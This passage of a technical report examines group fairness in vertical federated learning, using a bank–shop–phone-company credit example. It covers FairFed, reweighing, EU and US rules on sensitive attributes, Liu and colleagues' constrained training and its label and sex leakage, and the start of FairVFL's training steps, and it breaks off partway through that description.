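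If the active party has the sensitive attribute, as it does in the setting that Liu and colleagues study, the claim is wrong for all four methods. By the end of training, the server in that setting has each customer's score, label and sensitive attribute. It could then choose the thresholds without receiving anything more from the other parties, although Liu and colleagues say that threshold correction "cannot be implemented in a federated manner". It could calculate the weights for reweighing before the first training round.

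Their better argument is that adjusting decisions after training balances accuracy and fairness less well than building fairness into the training. That would make the method perform worse, but it would not make it impossible. Hardt and colleagues prove that a threshold rule can be the best possible fair rule if it starts from the best possible score, and that little is lost if the score is close to the best. The proof applies to scores that make full use of the features and the sensitive attribute, so it guarantees less for the credit model, which does not receive sex.

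The claim is right if nobody has recorded the sensitive attribute, s, because each of the four methods has s in its formula. A bank without s would have to estimate it from proxies or use another kind of method. But a bank with all its data in one place would have the same problem, so splitting the columns is not the cause.

In the cases between these extremes, a passive party or an outsider holds the sensitive attribute. The calculations are still possible, but joining the columns reveals information the parties wanted to keep private. The obstacle is largest here because different organisations hold the sensitive attribute and the labels. Qi and colleagues also separate the server from the labels. For this arrangement, "difficult to apply", a phrase they use elsewhere in the paper, is more accurate than "inapplicable".

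Choosing demographic parity, which ignores the label, doesn't help much because the bank already has the label. The bank still lacks the sensitive attribute s, and the law sometimes limits whether the phone company may share it.

### Why the methods for horizontal federated learning do not transfer

Most research on fairness between groups in federated learning concerns horizontal systems, where each participant has complete rows. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (Salazar, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) found 48 studies up to March 2025, of which only one, by Liu and colleagues, was about vertical systems. The count probably leaves out Qi and colleagues because they define fairness counterfactually, but the imbalance would still be large if their work were included.

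Suppose a northern and a southern bank train a credit model together. Both record their customers' sex, so each can measure the gap between men and women among its own customers.

| | Women who repay | Approved | Men who repay | Approved | Gap in true positive rates (women minus men) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern bank | 40 | 20 (50%) | 60 | 48 (80%) | −30 points |
| Southern bank | 10 | 9 (90%) | 40 | 30 (75%) | +15 points |
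| Both | 50 | 29 (58%) | 100 | 78 (78%) | −20 points |

Computing the overall gap requires only the totals in the last row. The banks can add these up with secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals the sum of several numbers but not the numbers themselves. The server can compute that 29 of 50 women and 78 of 100 men were approved, but not each bank's counts.

Ezzeldin and colleagues built FairFed on this idea. Each participant first applies a fairness method of its choice to its own data. In every round, the participants calculate the overall gap, and each compares it with its own. The server then gives more weight to the models of participants whose gap is close to the overall one. In the example, the northern bank's gap is 10 points from the overall gap and the southern bank's is 35 points from it, an average distance of 22.5. With the standard setting, the northern bank's weight rises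 by 0.225 − 0.10 = 0.125, and the southern bank's falls by the same amount. Starting weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would become 0.725 and 0.275.

The counting step already fails in a vertical system. Let N be the number of women who repay and whom the model approves. In a horizontal system with K participants, each one counts its own, and

N = N₁ + N₂ + … + N_K.

In the vertical example, let bᵢ be 1 if customer i repays and the model approves the loan, and let sᵢ be 1 if customer i is a woman. Then

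N = b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + … + bₙsₙ.

The bank has every b and the phone company has every s, so neither has a partial count to contribute, and a protocol that only adds up the parties' own counts can't help. They need one that multiplies b by s for each customer and reveals only the sum of the products. Such protocols exist, but they require more computation.

Even if the companies knew the overall gap, they could not use it as FairFed does. The northern and southern banks train copies of the same model, so the server can average the copies and count one more heavily than the other. Averaging the shop's weights with the phone company's would be meaningless, because the two sets of weights apply to different features.

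Reweighing has the same difficulty. Salazar and colleagues describe a horizontal method by Abay and colleagues in which participants send the server their counts, with noise added for differential privacy. The server calculates a single set of weights and sends it back to them. This works because each bank knows the sex of its own customers and can look up the right weight for each one. In the vertical example, the bank would receive the same four weights but would not know which one applies to each customer.

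More recent methods still rely on complete rows. *FedFACT* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes one method that acts during training and one that acts afterwards. Both penalise the gap across all participants and, if required, add a separate penalty for the gap within each participant. In the method that acts after training, participants share only updates to the weight of the overall penalty, and each adjusts its own decisions using its customers' scores and sensitive attributes. On Adult, with the rows divided unevenly among five participants, the demographic parity gap was 17.7 percentage points without correction, 9.8 with FairFed and 1.7 with this FedFACT method when it targeted the overall gap. Accuracy was 84.5%, 80.7% and 82.8% respectively.

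In a vertical system, no participant could run that last step alone, because it needs both the scores, which the bank has, and the sensitive attribute, which the phone company has. Sharing just one number, which looks very private, is possible only because each participant already has all the private information about its own customers.

*OursFed* (Xin, Lu and colleagues, March 2026) deals with participants that report their unfairness incorrectly, either because they do not trust the server or because their data or equipment is unreliable. It uses contracts that reward honest reports and statistical smoothing that reduces the effect of errors. On two real datasets, it improved fairness by 28.61% over earlier methods, with a trade-off of at most 2.7%. However, it assumes that every participant has a fairness value to report, and the phone company does not have one.

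Much current horizontal research is about a problem that hardly arises in vertical systems. Heilmann, Corbucci and colleagues (2026), in *FeDa4Fair*, warn of an "illusion of fairness", in which a model looks fair on average but is unfair to the customers of individual participants. In the two-bank example, the northern bank's model disadvantages women and the southern bank's disadvantages men, so the overall gap is smaller than the northern bank's own. One participant may also be biased by sex and another by race, so a correction for one attribute can be useless or harmful to the other participant. In the vertical example, the bank, the shop and the phone company all have the same customers, so each sensitive attribute has only one gap to measure and correct.

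The shared customers also rule out one method that works without the sensitive attribute. Liu and colleagues mention this method, by Mohri and colleagues, which trains for the worst possible mixture of the participants' data and may make the model fairer as a side effect. If the northern bank's customers are mostly men and the southern bank's mostly women, training for the worst mixture protects both sexes to some extent. In a vertical system, every mixture contains the same people in the same proportions, so changing the mixture doesn't change the balance of men and women.

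## Why can the parties not simply hand the sensitive attribute to one of them?

If the phone company sent the bank a column with each customer's sex, the bank would have all the data it needs for the four standard methods. EU law does not forbid this outright, because sex is not among the attributes it protects most strictly. A US bank generally may not ask for an applicant's sex or use it to decide who gets a loan. Ethnic origin is difficult to share in both the EU and the US.

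### Which attributes EU law protects most

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law and covers all information about identifiable people. Article 9 bans storing, sharing, calculating with or otherwise processing "special categories" of data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* lists these categories as race and ethnicity, political views, religion and philosophical beliefs, union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data that identify a person. The list does not include sex or age.

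The phone company can therefore send the bank its customers' sex if it follows the GDPR's ordinary rules. It needs a legal ground, must inform its customers, and may share only what the purpose requires. It recorded their sex to run phone contracts, so it would also have to show that correcting a bank's credit model is compatible with that purpose, or ask for consent. But the phone company faces much the same questions when it uses call records to train the bank's model, even though those records never leave its computers.

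### The EU's permission to use special categories against bias

Suppose the sensitive attribute is ethnic origin instead, and the phone company has recorded it. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, permits some processing of this kind of data. In the original text, Article 10(5) let providers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems are subject to the heaviest duties under the Act and include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

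Article 10(5) never took effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, deleted it and inserted a new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. Article 4a keeps the same safeguards but extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the providers and users of all other AI systems. Banks can already rely on it, although their duty to examine high-risk credit models for bias does not start until 2 December 2027.

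An organisation that relies on Article 4a must show that the processing is strictly necessary and meet six conditions:

| Condition | In the credit example |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough | If anonymous totals were enough to measure the gap, the bank could not justify collecting each customer's ethnic origin for that purpose |
| (b) Technical limits on reuse and strong security, including pseudonymisation | The bank could replace names with codes, but the codes would have to match its repayment records, so anyone with the key could identify the customers |
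| (c) Access only for authorised people, with records of who had it | The bank would probably have to keep the column away from its loan officers |
| (d) No transmission to other parties, and no access for them | The phone company could not send the column to the bank |
| (e) Deletion once the organisation has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes sooner | Group-specific thresholds need the attribute for new applicants, so the bank would have to keep collecting it |
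| (f) A written explanation of why the processing was strictly necessary | The bank would have to explain why totals or synthetic data were not enough |

Condition (d) is the most serious obstacle in vertical federated learning. The data must not be "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties". If the bank collected ethnic origin itself and was also the server, it could correct the model without breaking this condition, but it could not pass the column to the shop, the phone company or an outside server.

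Indirect disclosure may also breach the condition. The weights in reweighing, for example, often reveal a customer's group to the bank, and a regulator might well count that as access. Protocols that compute on encrypted values look safer, but Article 4a does not settle whether sending an encrypted attribute counts as transmitting it. It also leaves open whether a contractor who handles the data only on the bank's instructions is an "other party".

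The permission may also not extend to the phone company, which holds the attribute. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The bank is both. The phone company trains one part of the model but does not use the predictions or put its name on the system, so it is probably neither. In that case only the bank can rely on the permission, and it lacks the attribute.

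The phone company could ask its customers for explicit consent instead. The omnibus describes Article 4a as a legal basis under a different exception, the one for substantial public interest, so condition (d) probably does not apply to data shared by consent. But the bank would know the ethnic origin only of the customers who agreed.

The GDPR itself may change through a separate part of the digital omnibus, which covers data and privacy and was still going through the legislative process in July (DLA Piper, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that EU governments agreed their position on 21 October, and expects it to make personal data easier to use for training AI. The changes were still proposals on 17 November, when Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reported a trade-union institute's warning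 that they would weaken workers' data protection rights.

### What a US lender may ask

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. The CFPB applies the Act through Regulation B. Its *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* forbids a lender dealing with a loan to "inquire about" the race, colour, religion, national origin or sex of the applicant or anyone else. The ban is not limited to questions put to applicants, so a bank that asked the phone company for the column would probably break it too. Age is not on this list, and the bank may ask for it.

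There are several exceptions:

- **Mortgages.** Lenders generally have to ask for race, ethnicity and sex, so that regulators can monitor them.
- **Some small-business loans.** Lenders have to collect the same facts about the owners. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* describes a rule of 1 May 2026 that exempts more loans and reduces the data required.
- **Titles.** An application form may offer "Ms." or "Mr." if it makes clear that the choice is optional.
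- **Self-tests.** A lender may ask in order to check its own compliance with ECOA.

A US mortgage lender therefore has both the sensitive attribute and the label, as Liu and colleagues assume for their active party, but the law restricts how it can use them together. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender must not consider sex or race "in any aspect of a credit transaction", except where the law permits it. Group-specific thresholds break this rule directly, because a woman with a score of 0.55 would get a loan while a man with the same score would be refused. It is less clear whether reweighing and constrained training break it. The finished model never receives the applicant's sex, but the lender has used other customers' sex to build it. The rules also forbid taking sex into account in "any system of evaluating the creditworthiness of applicants".

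Age is much easier to use. A statistically sound scoring system may include it as an input, as long as it does not disadvantage applicants aged 62 or over.

A self-test could reveal a gap between women and men, but it would not give the bank data it could safely use to retrain the model, because the bank may not use applicants' answers about their sex to judge creditworthiness. The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* requires a self-test to produce facts that the lender could not get from its loan files or other credit records. A survey asking applicants their sex could qualify, but a statistical analysis of existing loan files would not. The bank can keep the results out of ECOA investigations and lawsuits if it corrects any likely violation, and it can show them to an outside auditor without losing this protection.

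### Unequal results without intent

Until 2026, Regulation B also recognised disparate impact, under which a neutral policy can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without a legitimate justification. The lender could have faced such a claim if its credit model refused more women through proxies. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April, removed this "effects test" from 21 July. The new text prohibits neutral criteria only if they are proxies designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people because of a protected characteristic.

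The CFPB argues that ECOA does not mention effects, and that earlier regulators relied only on congressional committee reports. It also cites a 2025 executive order against disparate-impact liability. Critics have a good answer in the Senate's 1976 report, which told courts that they "are free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the consumer law group NCLC, argues that the change severely weakens the agency's enforcement of fair lending. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* considers it unclear whether courts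 will agree with the CFPB. Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

The change gives a US bank less reason to correct the model and may make doing so riskier. Because the new text also mentions the intention of "advantaging" people, an opponent could argue that a bank breaks the rule when it deliberately adjusts its proxies to approve more women. A survey designed only to measure unequal approval rates may no longer count as a self-test, because the CFPB does not consider an unintended gap a violation. The April rule also stops lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who can join special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. These programmes used to be one of the few lawful ways to consider those attributes.

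### Reluctant customers, breaches and trade secrets

Even where the law allows sharing, customers may not want a bank to know their ethnic origin or state of health, since they cannot check what it does with the answer. In a US self-test, the bank has to tell them that they need not reply. Missing answers can then distort the result. Suppose 100 women and 100 men repay their loans, and the bank's model would have approved 60 of the women and 80 of the men. If 80% of the people it would have approved answer the question but only 40% of the others do, the bank will see 48 approvals among 64 women (75%) and 64 among 72 men (89%). It will therefore measure a gap of 14 percentage points when the true gap is 20.

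Every copy of the attribute also gives thieves another place to steal it. A leak from the phone company might reveal a customer's ethnic origin and call records. If the bank had a copy, a leak there could link their ethnic origin to debts and missed payments. The customer cannot change their ethnic origin after a leak, as they could a password.

The companies also have commercial reasons for caution. The phone company may worry that once the bank has the column, it will use it for marketing or stop paying for the phone company's help. This concern is stronger for detailed phone records than for sex, which a bank can often guess from a first name. The bank may prefer not to measure a gap that could later become evidence against it. The legal protection for self-tests is meant to reduce that fear.

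### The case for allowing access

Without the attribute, the bank cannot notice when its model discriminates through proxies. The EU accepts a version of this argument in the omnibus, which calls bias detection and correction a "substantial public interest" because they protect people from discrimination. Its example is risk-scoring tools for permits and licences, where bias could keep certain groups from public services. A Council of the EU document also presents the wider permission as a way to make data protection law easier to follow.

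The main objection is that giving a party the sensitive attribute makes deliberate discrimination easier. A loan officer who cannot see an applicant's race has fewer ways to act on it. Europe's data protection authorities took a middle position in January 2026. The National Law Review reports that they wanted any processing of sensitive attributes to stay strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards. The final text of Article 4a requires strict necessity.

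The case for access to the sensitive attribute is convincing when the aim is to measure bias, because none of the usual group measures works without it. The case for giving the bank a copy is weaker, because another organisation could hold the attribute and help with the calculation. Legislators can also require lenders to collect the data while limiting how they use it, as US mortgage law does, but those limits make it harder to correct a model.

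### Sex and age compared with race and health

The legal barriers differ more between attributes than research on vertical federated learning usually acknowledges:

| Attribute | EU: special category? | EU: does condition (d) apply if a company relies on Article 4a? | US: may a lender ask? | US: may a lender use it in scoring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | No | No | Only under an exception | Generally no |
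| Age | No | No | Yes | Yes, if it does not disadvantage people aged 62 or over |
| Race or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Only under an exception | Generally no |
| Health | Yes | Yes | Not on Regulation B's list, but a separate law generally forbids it | Generally no, under the same separate law |

In the EU, Article 9 and the conditions of Article 4a apply to race and health but not to sex or age, the attributes that Qi and colleagues used. A European bank might therefore lawfully obtain customers' sex and age from a partner. Liu and colleagues' tests on Compas and Crime, which concern race, are closer to the cases where EU law makes sharing hardest. In the US, sex is restricted nearly as much as race, while age is less restricted. Customers' reluctance, the risk of a breach and commercial secrecy can discourage sharing any of these attributes, but reluctance and the risk of a breach are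 likely to matter most for race and health.

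## Can fairness be imposed as a constraint on joint training?

Fairness can be imposed as a constraint on joint training if the organisation that runs the training already has the sensitive attribute. In the credit example, the bank would have to know each customer's sex as well as who repaid, so the examples below assume it does. Liu and colleagues proposed the constrained method in September 2021 and revised it in September 2022. It is one of the earliest fairness methods designed for vertical systems, and it adapts constrained training so that each company keeps its features and its part of the model to itself.

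### Turning the limit into a price

The method keeps the limit from the earlier account: the average losses of women and men who repaid, ℓ_w and ℓ_m, may differ by at most ε. The companies cannot minimise the joint loss L(θ) within this limit by each looking after its own part. The gap depends on everyone's weights together, so the shop has no way of telling whether a change in its own weights would break the limit. Liu and colleagues therefore use the dual form of the problem, which replaces the limit with a price. The gap stays within ε if ℓ_w − ℓ_m ≤ ε and ℓ_m − ℓ_w ≤ ε. Each inequality gets a multiplier, λ₁ or λ₂, that cannot be negative. Adding them to the loss gives an expression called the Lagrangian:

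min over θ, max over λ₁, λ₂ ≥ 0: L(θ) + λ₁(ℓ_w − ℓ_m − ε) + λ₂(ℓ_m − ℓ_w − ε).

If the loss for women exceeds the loss for men by more than ε, the first bracket is positive. The maximisation then raises λ₁, and the gap becomes more expensive for the model. If the gap is smaller than ε, both brackets are negative and the multipliers fall towards zero. Collecting the terms gives

L(θ) + (λ₁ − λ₂)(ℓ_w − ℓ_m) − ε(λ₁ + λ₂).

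The last term does not contain θ, so only the difference between the multipliers affects the model. This difference is the μ from the earlier account of constrained training. It is positive when women have the higher loss and negative when men do. At the solution, its size is the rate at which the average loss falls as the limit ε is loosened. If μ is 0.1, loosening ε by 0.01 lowers the average loss by about 0.001.

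The bank could instead fix μ in advance and treat the gap as an ordinary penalty. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, object that finding a suitable penalty takes a lot of computation and that the resulting model may still exceed the permitted gap. The search would be harder in a vertical system, where every trial run involves all the companies. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, compared the two approaches on US census data held in one place. A well-chosen penalty performed about as well as a constraint, but the results depended heavily on the choice of penalty.

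### One training round

Each company's local model turns a customer's features into one number, a partial score. The sum of the partial scores is the customer's total score, zᵢ. It is convenient here to write the label as yᵢ = 1 for a customer who repaid and yᵢ = −1 for one who defaulted, so that the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−yᵢzᵢ)). A round then has five steps:

1. Each company sends the server its partial score for every shared customer.
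2. The server adds the scores and calculates each customer's loss, then the average losses of women and men who repaid.
3. The server updates the multipliers. In the basic version of this step, λ₁ becomes max(0, λ₁ + η(ℓ_w − ℓ_m − ε)), where η is a small step size. The update for λ₂ swaps the two groups.
4. The server sends each passive party one number per customer, νᵢ.
5. Each passive party moves its weights a small step against Σᵢ νᵢ ∂zᵢₖ/∂θₖ, where zᵢₖ is its own partial score for customer i and θₖ its own weights.

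The number νᵢ is the rate at which the whole Lagrangian changes with the customer's total score:

νᵢ = [1/n + μ(wᵢ/n_w − mᵢ/n_m)] × ∂ℓᵢ/∂zᵢ.

Here wᵢ is 1 for a woman who repaid and 0 for anyone else, and mᵢ is 1 for a man who repaid and 0 for anyone else. The bracket combines the customer's group with the multipliers, and the derivative of the loss depends on the label.

The customer whose three partial scores were 0.9, −0.4 and 0.3 had a derivative of −0.31. We again assume that 20 women and 30 men out of 100 customers repaid, and that μ is 0.1. Then νᵢ is 0.015 × (−0.31) = −0.0047 if the customer is a woman, and 0.0067 × (−0.31) = −0.0021 if the customer is a man. The shop adjusts its weights to raise the score in both cases, but more than twice as strongly for the woman. For a customer of either sex with the same score who defaulted, νᵢ is 0.0069.

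If μ rises above 0.3, the bracket for men who repaid becomes negative, and training starts to lower the scores of these reliable borrowers. The constraint limits only the difference between the two losses, so the model can satisfy it by raising the loss for men as well as by lowering it for women.

The shop receives one number per customer regardless of the number of groups, because the server can add further terms to the same bracket. Kliachkin and colleagues, for example, constrained an income model across five marital statuses. Without a constraint, the losses for widowed, divorced and never-married people stayed above the limit, but the three constrained algorithms they tried kept all five groups within it.

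Equalized odds would need similar terms for customers who defaulted. Kliachkin and colleagues write equalized odds as a single limit on the sum of two loss gaps, one for people with the favourable label and one for everyone else. A gap against women who repaid could then cancel out a gap in favour of women who defaulted, which separate limits would avoid.

### Extra updates for the active parties

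The number νᵢ goes out of date as soon as the shop changes its weights, because the total score changes too. To recalculate it, the shop would need the customer's label and sex, the multipliers and the form of the loss, so it makes one update and waits for the next round.

The bank can continue to update its weights and recalculate its own partial scores while treating the other companies' scores as fixed. Salazar and colleagues explain that limiting each company to one update per round wastes time because the companies' computers run at different speeds. The extra updates matter most where communication is slow.

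In the 2021 version of the method, every party made several updates per round. The 2022 revision allows only active parties to do this, and adds messages designed to protect the labels and the sensitive attribute from passive parties. The change makes the method more private but reduces the saving. In the credit example, the two passive parties, the shop and the phone company, still have to wait for the server after every step.

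Liu and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches a δ-stationary point of the dual problem within a number of rounds of order δ⁻⁴. At such a point, small changes to the weights or the multipliers bring almost no further improvement, and δ measures the remaining slope. Halving δ multiplies the bound by 16. This is a worst-case rate, so training may finish much sooner in practice.

The proof covers "nonconvex-concave" problems. The loss may have many local minima, as it does for a neural network, but the Lagrangian must be concave in the multipliers. This condition always holds because the Lagrangian is linear in the multipliers. Liu and colleagues describe their remaining conditions as mild. Proofs of this type usually require gradients that change smoothly and multipliers that stay within a fixed range.

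The smoothness requirement rules out many neural networks because they use the ReLU function, max(0, t), which has a kink at zero. Kliachkin and colleagues reviewed algorithms for constrained training and found none with a guarantee for the general case, in which the network has kinks and the algorithm estimates both the loss and the constraint from samples of the data. Liu and colleagues' proof applies to a narrower class of problems that excludes ReLU networks, so a bank using one cannot rely on the proof. Even where the proof applies, a more accurate model with the same gap could exist, because a stationary point may be only a local minimum.

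### Accuracy and error gaps on Adult

Liu and colleagues tested the method on Adult, Compas and Crime, dividing each dataset's columns among six parties, only one of them active. These are their results for the linear model on Adult. The uncorrected model and the threshold correction are the ones described earlier.

| Method | Accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
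| No correction | 85.06% | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Constrained method, ε = 0.001 | 81.41% | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Threshold correction | 73.23% | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The constrained method was 3.65 percentage points less accurate than the uncorrected model, or about 37 more errors per 1,000 people. This loss is roughly a third of the uncorrected model's advantage over predicting the lower income for everyone, which would be 75% accurate.

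The threshold correction was much less accurate than the constrained method, but Liu and colleagues probably tested a poor version of it, as explained earlier. Even so, it left a smaller false negative gap. A better comparison would have been to tune the thresholds to match the constrained method's gaps and then compare accuracy.

The false positive gap shrank more than the false negative gap, which is odd because the method was meant to close the false negative gap. Its constraint applies only to people with the favourable label, which on Adult means those who earn more than $50,000, and errors about them are false negatives. The model probably raised women's scores in general. This would correct some false negatives but also create false positives among women who earned less, bringing women's false positive rate up to the men's.

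Gender was among the Adult features, which makes such a shift easy, since a linear model can raise every woman's score by changing one weight. No company gives the credit model the customer's sex, so it would have to act through purchases, phone use and other proxies. These are less precise, so narrowing the gap by the same amount could lower accuracy more. The Adult results are therefore probably better than a bank could expect if it is not allowed to score applicants by sex.

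### What ε controls

An ε of 0.001 is an extremely tight limit on the loss. Suppose the model gives every man who repaid a repayment probability of 0.60, for a loss of −ln 0.60 = 0.511, and gives every woman who repaid the same, slightly lower probability. The lowest probability the limit allows for women is 0.60 × e^(−ε):

| ε | Lowest probability for women who repaid | Approved if the bank requires 0.50 |
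|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.599 | Yes |
| 0.01 | 0.594 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.543 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.491 | No |

A larger ε loosens the constraint, so the model can be more accurate. Once ε exceeds the loss gap of the uncorrected model, the multipliers stay at zero and the constraint has no effect. With ε at 0.2, the bank could approve every man who repaid and refuse every woman who repaid without exceeding the limit.

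A very small ε doesn't guarantee equal decisions either. Suppose every man who repaid still has a probability of 0.60, while half of the women who repaid have 0.90 and half have 0.40. The low loss for the first half of the women offsets the high loss for the second, so their average loss is (0.105 + 0.916)/2 = 0.511, the same as the men's. The model satisfies the constraint even with ε = 0, yet the bank approves all of these men and only half of these women. A tighter limit therefore might not have removed the false negative gap of 0.08 on Adult.

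Khatti and colleagues propose a closer stand-in for the decision, a smooth curve that rises from 0 for a clear refusal to 1 for a clear approval. If every customer's value lies within γ of 0 or 1, and the groups' averages differ by at most ε, then the groups' approval rates differ by at most ε + 2γ, which is a useful limit when γ is small. Khatti and colleagues state the limit as ε + γ, which is too low. If every woman has the value γ and every man has 1 − γ, the averages differ by 1 − 2γ, but the approval rates differ by 1. The logistic loss offers no such guarantee because it has no upper bound.

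Their tests used centralised data and focused on demographic parity, but the idea should also work in Liu and colleagues' setting. The server already has each customer's score, label and sex, so it could use the new curve in the constraint and send a different νᵢ. The passive parties would not have to change anything.

The experiments by Kliachkin and colleagues also suggest that equal losses are a weak substitute for equal decisions. They trained small neural networks to predict income for 17,917 people in Oklahoma and limited the difference in average loss between white and non-white people, regardless of actual income. The switching subgradient method met this limit better than the other algorithms. On new data, however, it scored 0.168 for differences in true and false positive rates, worse than the 0.155 for a model without any constraint. This example needs some caution because the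 paper also describes the algorithm as favouring accuracy over the constraint, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results.

Another algorithm, SSL-ALM, adjusts multipliers much as Liu and colleagues' method does. It reduced the score from 0.155 to 0.108, while errors rose from 20.9% to 22.3%. It satisfied the constraint on the training data, but the gap drifted slightly away from zero on the test data. The bank would see the same effect with new applicants, since ε limits the gap only among customers in the training set, so it would have to check the finished model on people outside that set.

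### What a passive party can learn from νᵢ

Liu and colleagues prove that a passive party, such as the shop, cannot work out the private data behind νᵢ, including the label and the sensitive attribute, as long as it knows neither the form of the loss nor the multipliers.

The assumption about the loss could easily fail. Only a few loss functions are in common use, and the logistic loss is the usual choice for a yes/no outcome. Companies that build a model together are also likely to discuss which loss to use. The following calculation, which is not in Liu and colleagues' paper, shows what the shop could learn.

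Suppose all weights and multipliers start at zero. Every customer then has a total score of 0 and a loss of ln 2, so the gap between women and men is zero and the multipliers do not move. The derivative of the logistic loss at zero is −yᵢ/2, and the first message is

νᵢ = −yᵢ/(2n).

With 100 customers, the shop receives −0.005 for everyone who repaid and 0.005 for everyone who defaulted. If it knows the loss, it can work out every label after one round. Starting from small random weights would make the sizes of these numbers vary, but their signs would still reveal the labels, as in ordinary VFL training. The signs reveal the labels for any loss that falls as the score moves towards the right answer, as long as every bracket is positive, so the shop doesn't need to know the exact formula.

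The constraint adds a second leak, of the customer's sex. Suppose women who repaid make up a quarter of all customers, men who repaid make up another quarter, and μ has reached 0.1. The brackets are then

- for a woman who repaid, 1/n + 0.1/(n/4) = 1.4/n
- for a man who repaid, 1/n − 0.1/(n/4) = 0.6/n
- for anyone who defaulted, 1/n.

If the scores are still close to zero, the messages are close to −0.7/n, −0.3/n and 0.5/n. The shop sees three clusters, one of which contains only women and another only men. If it already knows the sex of one customer in either of those two, it can label both.

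The two clusters stay separate as long as every predicted repayment probability is between 30% and 70%. At the edge of that range, a woman with a probability of 70% gives 1.4 × 0.3 = 0.42, and a man with 30% gives 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Outside the range, the clusters can overlap, and a single message may not reveal a customer's sex. How much the shop learns therefore depends on whether the multipliers grow before the predictions become confident. Messages about customers who defaulted don't reveal their sex in this way, but they would if the bank switched to equalized odds, because the constraint would then cover those customers too.

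The theorem is compatible with this calculation because it assumes that the shop neither knows nor guesses the loss. It also covers only exact recovery, and a shop that sorts most customers correctly has learned a great deal without it. Liu and colleagues recommend differential privacy for stronger protection.

*Enforcing fairness in private federated learning* (2021) describes how to add differential privacy to a similar method for a setting in which each participant has complete records. This method also trains with multipliers. It limits the size of each individual update and adds Gaussian noise, both for the model's weights and for the multipliers. The multipliers need noise because the server calculates them from group averages, which are affected by each person's sex and label.

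In a vertical system the noise would have to be large, because each message is about one person. With the brackets above, νᵢ can lie between −1.4/n and 1/n, a range of 2.4/n. By the earlier formula for Gaussian noise, hiding a person's place in that range with a privacy parameter of 1 and δ = 0.00001 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 11.6/n, several times the size of the message. Much of this noise cancels out when the shop adds up its customers. For a feature that is always 1 or −1, the noise in the total would be 11.6/√n, or 0.037 with 100,000 customers, while the strongest possible signal in the first round is 0.5. But spreading the same protection over 100 rounds would make the noise about ten times as large, or 0.37 in each round. A bank with only a few thousand customers could hardly train a useful model this way.

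### The bank must already know everyone's sex

More importantly, Liu and colleagues' method assumes that the bank and the server already have the sensitive attribute. Only the passive parties have limited access to it, although Wasif and colleagues write that early constrained approaches in VFL pursued group fairness "despite limited access to sensitive attributes".

If the phone company were the only one to record sex, redesigning the messages to the shop would not be enough, because the bank also needs the brackets to update its own weights. A bank that has the sex column could also use any of the four standard methods. The constrained method lets such a bank correct the model during joint training, with a limit it can set in advance and without asking the other companies for their features.

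The assumption is harder to meet with several active parties, because each needs its own copy of the labels and the sensitive attribute. This is also the setting where the extra local updates would save the most time. If the attribute were ethnic origin and a European bank relied on Article 4a of the AI Act, the bank could not send those copies to the other companies.

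## Can the parties learn a shared representation that hides the sensitive attribute?

Unlike the constrained method, FairVFL, by Qi and colleagues, doesn't require the bank to already know every customer's sex. The phone company keeps the sex column, and the parties train the model so that the unified representation no longer reveals a customer's sex. In the published tests, attackers who tried to recover sex from this representation did little better than random guessing. But the tests don't prove that the information is gone, and they don't measure whether the model's decisions became fairer.

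### How FairVFL trains the model

FairVFL separates the server from the bank. The bank has the labels, and a separate server that all the companies trust combines what they send. In the running example, the phone company both contributes features and holds the sensitive attribute. A training round has seven steps:

1. The companies send the server their local representations for a batch of customers. In the experiments, each representation has 400 numbers.
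2. The server combines them into the unified representation H. It uses attention, a technique in which the model calculates how much weight each input should get. One attention layer adjusts each local representation in light of the others, since a large purchase may mean something different for a customer with large debts. A second layer takes a weighted average.
3. The server adds noise to H for privacy and sends it to the bank. The bank's model predicts repayment, compares the prediction with the label and returns a gradient.
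4. The server runs H through a small neural network, the mapper A. This gives a much shorter protected representation, a = A(H), with 32 numbers for sex and 64 for age. The server sends a to the phone company.
5. The phone company trains a discriminator, a model that predicts sex from a, and returns a gradient. The server uses this to improve the mapper, so that a retains what H reveals about sex.
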